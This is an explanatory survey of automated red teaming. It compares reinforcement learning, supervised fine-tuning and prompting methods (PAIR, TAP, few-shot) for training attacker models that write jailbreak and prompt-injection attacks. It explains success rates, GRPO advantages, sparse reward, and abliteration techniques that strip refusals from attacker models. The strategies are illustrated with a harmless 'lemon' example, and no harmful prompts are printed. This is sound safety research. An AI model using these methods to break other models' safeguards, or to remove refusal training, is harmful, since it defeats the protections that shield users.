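# Automated generation of jailbreak prompts: reinforcement learning compared with prompting

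## What is compared when reinforcement learning is set against prompting?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. With language models, the attacks are mostly text. A developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, and a tester tries to write a message, called a jailbreak, that gets the forbidden answer anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and many still do, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly used a second language model to write them. To make this second model good at the task, they can prompt it with instructions, examples or a record of what it has already tried. Or they can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

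Suppose a company runs a chatbot that must never say the word "lemon", and a second model tries to make it do so. The chatbot is the *target model* (papers also call it the victim or defender), and the second model is the *attacker model*. The *objective* is the forbidden behaviour that the attacker tries to obtain, in this case a reply containing "lemon". A *strategy* is a general approach, such as asking a question whose natural answer is the forbidden word, and it would work just as well against a ban on "cinnamon". The *attack prompt* is the exact text sent to the chatbot, for example "Which yellow fruit does a baker grate over a drizzle cake?" *TRAP* (2026), which describes an attack system built around a catalogue of strategies, makes the same distinction between a strategy, which is independent of any objective, and a prompt, which is the final text for one objective.

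A *judge* also has to decide whether the attack worked. A few lines of code can do this for the lemon rule, once someone has decided whether "lemonade" or "l-e-m-o-n" counts. For real objectives, the judge is usually a classifier or another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns that a test for whether a reply contains the word "hibiscus" is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety. The lemon rule likewise illustrates how the parts of an attack fit together, but it doesn't show how hard a model's real refusals are to break.

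Such tests usually report an *attack success rate*, or ASR, but the term covers two quantities. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for these attacks, defines it for a given behaviour as the share of test cases that elicit that behaviour. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) instead counts an objective as a success if at least one of N attempts at it works. Suppose the company bans twenty words, "lemon" among them, and the attacker makes ten attempts at each. If the attacker elicits ten of the words exactly once each and the others never, it has succeeded in 5% of its attempts and on 50% of its objectives, and either figure could correctly be called the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues note that, despite the name, published ASRs generally count the objectives an attacker met and not the attacks that worked, so a reader has to check how many attempts each objective received.

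The main reason to automate the writing of attacks is cost. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, noted that paying people to write test cases is expensive, which limits how many a developer gets and how varied they are. Their cautionary example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked in 2016 into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers, using a kind of attack the company had overlooked. A developer has to defend against every attack, because an outsider needs only one that works. A second reason, which has since become more important, is that developers also want attacks as training material to make the next target more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an attacker model the company trained by reinforcement learning, gives this reason and adds that human exercises cannot supply enough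 attacks or enough variety.

Language models can easily generate many attacks, but attacks that are both new and effective are harder to get. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies or produce novel ones that fail.

### Two questions that sort the methods

Most ways of running an attacker model differ in whether the attacker sees the results of its attempts and whether its weights change.

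In *zero-shot prompting*, the attacker gets an instruction and no examples, and the answer to both questions is no. *Best-of-N sampling* repeats this N times with an unchanged attacker and counts a success if any attempt works. The fiftieth attempt at "lemon" uses nothing from the first forty-nine, but it is another chance to succeed, and extra chances can help a good deal against a target that occasionally gives way.

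*Few-shot prompting* adds several example attacks to the instruction. When a person chooses the examples, the prompt still contains no information about the attacker's own results, but it does contain some when the examples are the attacker's own earlier successful attempts. Perez and colleagues used the second kind, so their few-shot method is a stronger form of prompting than the name suggests.

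With *in-context feedback*, the attacker sees its earlier attempts and their results, while its weights stay fixed. In PAIR, the method of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the attacker receives its failed prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, then writes a new prompt. TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), extends PAIR by branching into several revisions at each step and keeping only a limited number of attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, found that one frozen attacker, given the same number of queries, broke the target more often when it could refine its attempts in sequence than when each attempt was independent.

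The remaining methods change the attacker's weights. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the attacker to write text like the attempts that worked and discards the failures. *Reinforcement learning* gives every attempt a numerical score, called a *reward*, and trains on the full range of scores. Much recent work does this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt relative to others made for the same objective.

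| Method | Does the attacker see its results? | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No | No |
| Best-of-N sampling | No | No |
| Few-shot prompting | Only if the examples are its own successes | No |
| In-context feedback | Yes, in its prompt | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not in its prompt; successes become training text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Through the reward, and in some systems in its prompt too | Yes |

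The distinction in the last row is less clear than in the others because researchers combine the two routes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains attackers that read each of the target's replies before writing the next message, so results reach the attacker through both its prompt and its training. *Red-TTT* (2026) updates the attacker's weights during the attack on a single objective, so training and testing overlap. It compares this attacker with a frozen best-of-N attacker that makes the same number of attempts.

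"Reinforcement learning against prompting" can therefore refer to different experiments. The cleanest compares one model before and after training, using the same instruction, so that only the weights differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues set up their main baseline this way, giving the untrained models the same strategy instructions as the trained ones. Comparing a trained attacker with TAP also changes the feedback, the number of attempts, and often the attacker model itself. Such a comparison can show which system works better, but not how much of the difference came from training.

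### The first head-to-head comparison

Bullwinkel and colleagues credit Perez's group, then at DeepMind, with introducing the use of reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The group's 2022 study also compared this method with alternatives that need less compute, and it remains the natural place to start.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on internet text and other sources. The researchers turned Gopher into a chatbot only by starting each conversation with a prompt that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, but with a different prompt. To judge the replies, the researchers fine-tuned a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which paid participants had tried to provoke chatbots. This classifier estimated the probability that a reply was offensive,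 and a probability of 0.5 or above counted as a successful attack.

The attacker's task was to write a question that might open a conversation. It could ask anything, and any offensive reply counted as a success, so it did not have to extract specific content.

For the zero-shot method, the researchers sampled half a million distinct questions. The prompt was a single neutral line introducing a list of questions to ask someone. Even so, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures.

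Perez and colleagues then used those scored questions as examples in a method they call stochastic few-shot generation. Each time the attacker was to write a new question, they put five of the old ones into its prompt. They drew the five at random, giving each question a chance proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that its reply was offensive and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. They used T = 0.1, which made a question scored 0.9 about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.5, and nearly 3,000 times as likely as one scored 0.1. They drew at random to keep the examples, and so the new questions, varied.

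For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded. Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model and rewarded it according to the judge's probability. Without a constraint, this training can collapse onto one question that always earns a high reward, so they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model and trained at three penalty strengths. They also scored questions that human participants had written for the provocation dataset.

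| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive | Self-BLEU (higher = more repetitive) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
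| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human participants | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The first column gives the share of questions that succeeded, counting each question as one attempt. The most successful trained attacker succeeded more than eleven times as often as the zero-shot attacker and more than five times as often as the few-shot one. Ruder questions don't explain its success, since fewer than a fifth of its questions were offensive in themselves, compared with more than a third of the human ones, which succeeded far less often. Supervised learning, which trained the attacker on past successes, barely improved on few-shot prompting, which showed it past successes in the prompt. The large gains appeared only when training used the reward.

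The last two columns show that the questions became less varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of each question overlaps with that of others from the same method, was twice as high with the weakest penalty as with zero-shot prompting. In the weakest-penalty run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if invisible, as if it were a person, tended to produce unpleasant answers. The 42.3% figure therefore greatly overstates how much the attacker discovered, since a large part of it comes from repeating one discovery. With the strong penalty, the trained attacker's questions were about as varied as the human participants' by Self-BLEU and slightly more successful, which is a much smaller gain but arguably a more useful one.

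There is also reason to think that prompting could have done better. In a side experiment with a smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, the researchers gradually lowered the temperature so that more of the examples in the prompt came from the highest-scoring questions. Success rose from 4.3% with zero-shot prompting to 13.4% at the lowest temperature, while Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. That success rate almost matches the large attacker's after reinforcement learning with the strong penalty, and it required no change to any weights. The questions did get cruder, however, and 36.1% were themselves offensive. The study did not train the small attacker with reinforcement learning or try lower temperatures with the large one, so it never compared its best prompting with its best training on the same model. The comparison of single questions also lacked a zero-shot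 prompt that asked for provocation, although the researchers wrote one for a separate experiment with whole conversations. The trained and zero-shot attackers used the same neutral prompt, which isolates the effect of the weights but means that the baseline was never instructed to attack.

A later replication makes the ranking look even less settled. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller public models, using GPT-2 Large as the attacker and the chatbot BlenderBot as the target. Zero-shot prompting drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time and few-shot prompting 14.7%. Reinforcement learning drew them 4.15% of the time when the attacker had first been fine-tuned on successful zero-shot questions, and 68.91% when it had first been fine-tuned on successful few-shot questions. Fine-tuning alone had already brought the second attacker to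 42.05%. Whether reinforcement learning beat few-shot prompting therefore depended on the examples used for fine-tuning beforehand. Reinforcement learning also reduced variety here, with 83% of the attacker's lines containing the same sexual word.

None of this could show how the methods compare against a model that refuses. Gopher had been prompted to be polite but not trained to refuse requests, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe current frontier models as trained to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) tested adapted versions of the zero-shot and few-shot methods with specific harmful behaviours as objectives, and their results suggest how much this training matters. Against Zephyr 7B, which was tuned for helpfulness but not to avoid harm, the two methods succeeded in 60.0% and 62.0% of cases. Making the harmful request directly worked about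 65% of the time, so the attacks added nothing. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size that had gone through several rounds of safety training against human attackers, the methods succeeded in 2.0% and 4.3% of cases.

The change of objective matters too. An attacker that needs any offensive remark can settle on whatever topic works, as happened with the "invisible" questions. One that needs a particular forbidden answer has to keep its prompt tied to that answer, and a trick that works for one objective may be useless for the next. The 2022 attacker, Gopher, also had no refusal training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers start from ordinary assistant models and have to learn, among other things, to stop refusing the task. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning in present-day studies may therefore come from overcoming refusal training that Gopher never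 had.

Mazeika and colleagues left part of the gap unfilled. Their benchmark began with figures for the 2022 prompting methods but not for the supervised and reinforcement learning versions, which would have required fine-tuning a separate attacker for each behaviour and exceeded their computing budget. Later studies of trained attackers use this benchmark to report success.

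## Why is a described strategy not yet a working prompt?

The strategy against the lemon chatbot is to ask a question whose natural answer is the forbidden word. A language model can easily understand this one-line strategy, but somebody still has to write the question. *TRAP* places a *template* between the strategy and the attack prompt, which is reusable wording that expresses the strategy but leaves the objective blank. For the lemon rule, the template might be "Which [colour] [kind of food] does a baker add to [dish]?" Filling in the blanks can produce the drizzle-cake question or, with a brown spice and an apple pie, a question aimed at "cinnamon".

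An attacker can turn a strategy into a template and then a prompt without knowing anything about the chatbot, so the prompt may not work. One chatbot answers the cake question with "lemon". Another, whose developer anticipated riddles, answers "a citrus fruit". A third, whose developer was more cautious, refuses to discuss fruit at all. The strategy, template and prompt are identical in all three cases, but each developer trained or instructed the chatbot differently, and a description of the strategy doesn't include that information.

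TRAP's results suggest that how well a strategy works depends on the target model. Before testing, the researchers compiled 164 strategies in 11 families from published jailbreaks. One part of the system picks a strategy without seeing the objective, and a separate part turns that strategy into a prompt. The researchers ranked the eight most-used families by how well they worked against each of six targets. Hiding or scrambling the request came first against DeepSeek V3.2 and last against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A family they call domain camouflage came first against Mistral 7B and Qwen3 235B but sixth against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Against a seventh target, GPT-OSS 120B, no attack succeeded on any of 520 objectives, with up to ten attempts at each. The rankings are not a controlled comparison, because the system favoured whatever seemed to be working and so tried some families more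 often than others.

Mazeika and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale by running 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every method did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. Success rates differed greatly between model families but were similar within them, where size made no consistent difference, even between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size. Outsiders usually cannot inspect those, so they have to find out what works by trying.

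The claim that success depends on the target is therefore well tested. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that this dependence is why attackers who have only a description fail. Untrained attackers also fail for reasons that have little to do with the target.

### How untrained attackers fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues give examples of what their attackers wrote before and after training. The paper shows four kinds of failure, and each has a harmless equivalent in the lemon game.

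The attacker model may reveal the attack to its target. Asked for a message to the lemon chatbot, it may write "Certainly, here is a question that should trick the chatbot", then the question, then an offer to revise it, all of which goes to the target. In one example, an untrained Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, similarly surrounded its attack with remarks meant for whoever had set the task.

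A prompt may also restate the objective. In the lemon example, it would be "I'm writing a story about a greengrocer. Please say 'lemon'." This prompt has a strategy, a fictional frame, but the frame doesn't help because the request beside it is the one the chatbot already refuses. The Qwen2.5-14B example had the same fault, and the target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, refused. The trained version of the same model, given the same objective, also chose a fictional frame and succeeded. The choice of strategy therefore doesn't explain the different results in this pair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute to whether the request made use of the frame.

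Some attacker models refuse to write the jailbreak prompt. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, reasoned at length and refused because helping would break its own safety rules. The system sent this refusal to GPT-4.1 as if it were an attack, and GPT-4.1 replied with thanks and an offer of support. Without training, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 0.0% of objectives from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and on 0.5% of those from HarmBench.

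Finally, the attacker may carry out the objective instead of writing a prompt for it. For example, when told to make the chatbot say "lemon", it may just say "lemon". Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as common when they train attackers over several messages, and they added a check that gives no credit for prompts formatted like answers, with code blocks or numbered lists. Their evidence comes from training, so it is less clear how often an untrained attacker makes the same mistake.

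Three of these failures look like the result of habits learned as an assistant. Developers train assistants to address the person instructing them, answer questions and refuse harmful work, but an attacker has to address someone else, leave the question unanswered and do the harmful work. This is an interpretation. The paper does not count how often each failure occurs, and its diagnoses are readings of chosen examples. It also does not test whether a failed prompt would have worked with the covering remarks removed.

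Untrained attackers sometimes succeed. With a single message, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 23.3% of the AdvBench objectives and 33.0% of the HarmBench ones. When it could send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next, it succeeded on 59.1% and 60.0%. We would expect such a large gain if the attacker had been missing information about the target. But five messages also give it more chances and let it approach the objective gradually, so the comparison can't show how much the information itself helped.

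### Is refusal the whole problem?

A simpler explanation is that attackers built from safety-trained assistants fail because they refuse to attack, and that they would attack well if the refusals were removed. This explanation has some merit. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that safety-aligned models typically refuse to take part in red teaming, and that earlier researchers mostly worked around the problem by choosing attackers with little safety training. For Qwen3.5-9B, refusal may well account for nearly all of the initial failure.

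Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the explanation with attacker models that no longer refused, which they obtained through three techniques. *Abliteration* removes the internal direction associated with refusal from a model's weights. GRP-Obliteration uses reinforcement learning to undo safety training. The third technique is supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers used to make an uncensored version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The target was always GPT-4.1, and the figures are shares of objectives.

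| Attacker | Refusals | Messages allowed | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | In place | One | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Removed (GRP-Obliteration) | One | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | In place | Up to five | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Removed (GRP-Obliteration) | Up to five | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Removed (GRP-Obliteration) | One | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed (abliteration) | One | 14.1% | 14.0% |
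| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Removed (abliteration) | One | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | Removed (fine-tuning) | One | 2.5% | 6.5% |

Only Qwen2.5-14B appears both with and without its refusals, so only its results show the effect of removing them. The uncensored version scored between one and eight percentage points lower in all four comparisons. The paper reports no repeated runs for these attackers, so it is safer to read this as no gain than as harm. The other uncensored models appear without their original versions, so their results show that an uncensored model, even one as capable as GPT-4o, can still be a poor attacker, but not whether it was worse before its refusals were removed.

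Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient". The table supports "insufficient", but "necessary" is harder to justify, since Qwen2.5-14B did at least as well with its refusals in place. Perhaps that model seldom refused this task to begin with, so there was little to remove, but the paper gives no refusal rates for the attackers. The researchers did not test a version of Qwen3.5-9B with its refusals removed, although it was the obvious candidate because it typically refused and hardly ever produced a working attack.

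Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated models from the Gemma and Qwen families on a betting task. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. The Gemma model became less confident, while the Qwen model became more confident. Some of an abliterated attacker's weakness could therefore be a side effect of the procedure. This caution applies most directly to the two abliterated models in the table. The Qwen2.5-14B comparison used GRP-Obliteration, whose side effects this study did not measure.

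Panfilov and colleagues provide a second test, with many more models. They removed the refusals of 22 attackers by fine-tuning them on close to 1,500 harmful examples, then ran them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. The attackers followed established methods, including PAIR and TAP, and got up to 25 attempts at each objective. Their average success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success also fell sharply once a target's score exceeded the attacker's. The 22 attackers should have done about equally well if refusal had been the only obstacle, so it's hard to believe that it was. The result doesn't identify the missing skill, though, because more capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways.

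Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their uncensored GPT-4o succeeded on 11.6% of AdvBench objectives when it had several messages and the usual strategy instructions, but on 45.8% when they ran it through Crescendo, an existing procedure that escalates gradually over a conversation. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it could evidently attack much better than it did when the researchers merely described a strategy to it.

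### When advice makes the attacker worse

If a bare instruction fails because it leaves the attacker without a plan, adding advice on strategy should help. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested this incidentally in *David vs. Goliath*, while preparing baselines for an attacker they trained by reinforcement learning.

In the experiments, the target is an assistant that operates software tools in a simulated workplace, with access to data such as email and bank records. The attacker has no tools and can only try to talk the assistant into taking a forbidden action. A program checks whether the assistant took exactly that action, so success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text. The untrained attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, tested with two prompts. The plain prompt stated the goal and the rules of the interaction. The advised prompt added an attacker's role, general guidance on choosing and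 adapting a strategy, and a reminder to avoid suspicion. With each prompt, it made 100 attempts at each of 41 tasks, and the success rates below are shares of those attempts.

| Target | Success, plain | Success, advised | Refusals, plain | Refusals, advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.5% | 1.7% | 82.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 64.7% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 37.7% | 28.4% |
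| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 31.1% | 16.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 41.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 88.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 2.1% | 88.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 84.9% | 61.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 69.9% |

The advice raised success against five targets, by less than two percentage points each, and lowered it against six, by more than ten points in three cases. One of the five gains is also doubtful because the plain-prompt results for the two Llama models are identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

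Nellessen and Kachman treat the advised attacker as the stronger of the two and use it as their main baseline. That is fair for Qwen 2.5 32B, the target they later trained against. But they chose the 41 tasks because an untrained attacker almost always failed at them against that target, so the rise from 0.5% to 1.7% compares two rates near zero. The other targets played no part in the selection, so they are better evidence of the advice's effect. Even there, the individual falls are uncertain because there were only 41 tasks. For DeepSeek V3.1, the 95% confidence intervals run from 14.3% to 38.3% with the plain prompt and from 3.9% to 16.0% with the advised one, so they overlap slightly. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap a good deal more.

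Every target refused the advised attacker less often than the plain version, even the six where it also succeeded less often. Against DeepSeek V3.1, at least 43% of the advised attacker's attempts must have ended with neither a refusal nor the forbidden action, compared with at most 35% for the plain version. The study did not count confused responses as refusals, so a likely explanation is that disguising a request also makes it less clear. In the lemon game, this would be a hint so subtle that the chatbot answers "orange". This explanation is a guess that Nellessen and Kachman did not test, but it fits the task, which required one exact action and gave no credit for anything close to it.

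On some targets, then, the direct request was the better attack. On Zephyr 7B in HarmBench, it did as well as the zero-shot and few-shot methods. A strategy is meant to get around a target's defenses, and using one against a weakly defended target can make the attack less successful.

The advice looks better if the attacker has several tries. Nellessen and Kachman also report Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it barely changed, from 58.3% with the plain prompt to 57.7% with the advised one, although success per attempt dropped by twelve percentage points. Against Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 46.9% to 55.8%, although success per attempt was practically unchanged. The advised attacker seems to have succeeded on more tasks but less reliably on each. That could suit a tester who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

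### What examples add

If a description is too abstract, it helps to show the attacker some attacks that worked, as it did in the 2022 DeepMind study. There are several reasons to expect this to help only partly, some better supported by evidence than others.

An example shows what a successful attack looked like but not why it succeeded. Suppose the drizzle-cake question made the chatbot say "lemon". It may have worked because it was about baking, because it was short, because it never mentioned the rule, or just by chance. A new question could copy some of these features and miss the one that mattered. To find out which one mattered, the attacker would need to see similar questions that failed, but the usual few-shot prompt contains only successes.

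This argument is mostly inference, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SRTJ*, provide some support for it. Instead of training weights, their attack system stores rules, each recording the strategic intent behind a successful attack. A language model then writes a new prompt from the rules the system selects. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that templates are tied to particular wording and carry over poorly to new objectives. When they replaced the rules with a plain store of every successful prompt, the success rate against Llama 3 8B dropped substantially. The plain store was also larger, with 171 prompts averaging 1,623 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 56 rules averaging 800. However, the change also removed the system's filtering and pruning of weak entries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from giving the model prompts instead of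 the reasons behind them.

The examples may also come from a different target. Because the best strategy varies so much between chatbots, an attack that worked on one could mislead an attacker facing another. None of these studies tests this directly by varying only the source of the examples. TRAP comes closest, comparing its system's results on 52 objectives with and without a store of earlier successes. The store came from other attack methods, public jailbreaks and manual attempts, so presumably much of it had worked on some other model.

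The examples were often useful, whether or not they were borrowed. With the store, TRAP succeeded on 32 of the 52 objectives against GPT-4o mini, up from 12 without it, and on 41 against Llama 4 Scout, up from 34. Against four other targets, the store raised or lowered the total by only one or two objectives, which could easily be due to chance. TRAP had little room to improve against those four because it already succeeded on more than 84% of objectives without examples. Lack of room doesn't explain the result against GPT-OSS 120B, where TRAP failed on every objective with and without the store.

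This is evidence against the idea that examples from elsewhere are generally a hindrance, but it isn't quite a test of few-shot prompting, where a model is shown the retrieved attack and asked for another like it. TRAP uses fixed rules to combine pieces of wording from the old attack with the new prompt. It still relies on feedback from the current target to find out what that target is vulnerable to and choose a strategy.

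The most practical difficulty is that an attacker starting against a well-defended target has few successes of its own to use as examples. Qwen3.5-9B had no successes on the AdvBench test objectives before training. The DeepMind researchers avoided this shortage because they counted any offensive reply as a success. Li and colleagues' system starts with an empty store, so it must make unguided attempts until one works. Against Qwen 2.5 32B, Nellessen and Kachman's advised attacker succeeded about 70 times in 4,100 attempts, and on the tasks where it succeeded at all, the first success took 52 attempts on average. An ordinary few-shot prompt could use those 70 prompts as examples but would never include the other 4,000 or so, which contain most of the evidence about what this target resists.

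## How does reward turn failed attempts into a better attacker?

Reinforcement learning can also learn from failed attempts by comparing them with better ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the method behind much of this work, using answers to mathematics problems as the attempts. Training an attacker follows the same loop, with jailbreak prompts as the attempts.

The training program picks an objective, such as getting the target chatbot to say "lemon", and the attacker writes a group of different attempts at it. Each attempt is sent to the target, and a judge scores the reply. The program compares the scores within the group and adjusts the attacker's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely and those like the lower-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted attacker then writes the next group, usually for another objective, and the process repeats many times.

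*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik et al., 2026) describes a version of this loop that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses to test the filters around financial-services models. The part of the system that updates the weights never contacts the target or the judge. It receives only the attempts and their scores, so all its information about the target comes from one number per attempt. If the lemon chatbot refuses and explains that it can't discuss fruit, a PAIR attacker can read the explanation and try another approach, but the weight update reflects only that the attempt scored zero.

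### Comparing attempts within a group

Suppose the attacker tries four times to make the chatbot say the forbidden word "lemon", and the judge scores each reply from 0 to 1. The first two times, the attacker asks for the word outright and the chatbot refuses, so both attempts score 0. The third time, the attacker asks which fruit a baker grates over a drizzle cake, and the chatbot's answer, "a citrus fruit", scores 0.2 for coming close. The fourth time, the attacker asks what children sell from a stall in summer, and the answer, "lemonade", scores 0.9 because the judge treats it as almost the forbidden word.

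GRPO converts each score into an *advantage*:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The four lemon rewards average 0.275, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the advantages are −0.74, −0.74, −0.20 and +1.69. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely.

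The drizzle-cake question gets a negative advantage because it scored below the group's average, even though it did better than the direct requests. In a group with three refusals, it would have scored highest and received a positive advantage. The average rises as the attacker improves, so training may later discourage a kind of attempt that it encouraged early on.

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens in an attempt according to the attempt's advantage. In the basic version of GRPO, all the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so training reinforces "stall" and "in" equally, regardless of which one mattered. Training separates useful wording from the rest by comparing attempts. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so wording that appears in all four attempts gets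 pushed up and down by roughly equal amounts, and its probability stays about the same. Wording found only in the better attempts gets a net push upward. Over many groups, the effects of accidental features of successful attempts should tend to cancel out, while the effects of features that regularly help should accumulate.

Supervised fine-tuning on successes makes no such comparison. *DeepSeekMath* tested GRPO against a method that trained only on the model's correct answers, all weighted equally. GRPO did better on both mathematics benchmarks, but it also used graded scores, so learning from failures may not explain the whole improvement. In the same experiments, training on answers from the current model was at first no better than training on answers from the starting model, but it was clearly better later, once the two models differed more.

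Dividing by σ can give a near miss the same advantage as a complete success. In a group with three zeros and one higher score, the higher score gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it is 1 (a complete success), 0.2 (a near miss) or 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions on which the answers vary little. It can help against a difficult target, since the first small sign of progress gets as large an advantage as a complete success would. But random variation in the judge's scores is amplified in the same way. Liu, Kemik and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding groups whose scores barely differ and by adding a larger constant to σ, which shrinks the advantages when the spread is small.

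### When every attempt fails

If the chatbot refuses all four attempts, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Every reward equals the average and σ is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantages to zero when this happens, so the attacker has used four queries without any change to its weights. The same thing happens when all four attempts succeed equally well.

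Researchers call this problem *sparse reward*, and it is the main difficulty in training an attacker against a well-defended target. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in training RL-Hammer, an attacker that uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. With plain GRPO, the attacker reached about 60% success against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defenses, even after long training.

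If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^G and succeeds completely with probability p^G. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls a group "informative" if it contains at least one success and at least one failure, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of eight, this gives the following figures.

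| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of groups that are informative |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A target that nearly always complies gives the attacker as little information as one that nearly always refuses, but near-constant refusal is worse for a tester because the attacker hasn't learned anything yet. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning problems.

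*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much the starting success rate can matter, using a small model and school mathematics problems. With one prompt, the model got 0.08% of its answers right. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one, and a training run of 6,400 groups would include only about 40 that the model could learn from. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, which made about 80% of groups useful for learning, and the researchers used that prompt for training. A better prompt can therefore make reinforcement learning possible, which complicates any comparison between the two methods.

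Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that an attacker trained with plain GRPO against a strong defense fixed on the wording of the few attempts that worked. Its attempts became more and more alike, and it stopped finding new ones. Their system counteracts this by rewarding more varied output when successes are scarce. It also multiplies the advantage of a rare success.

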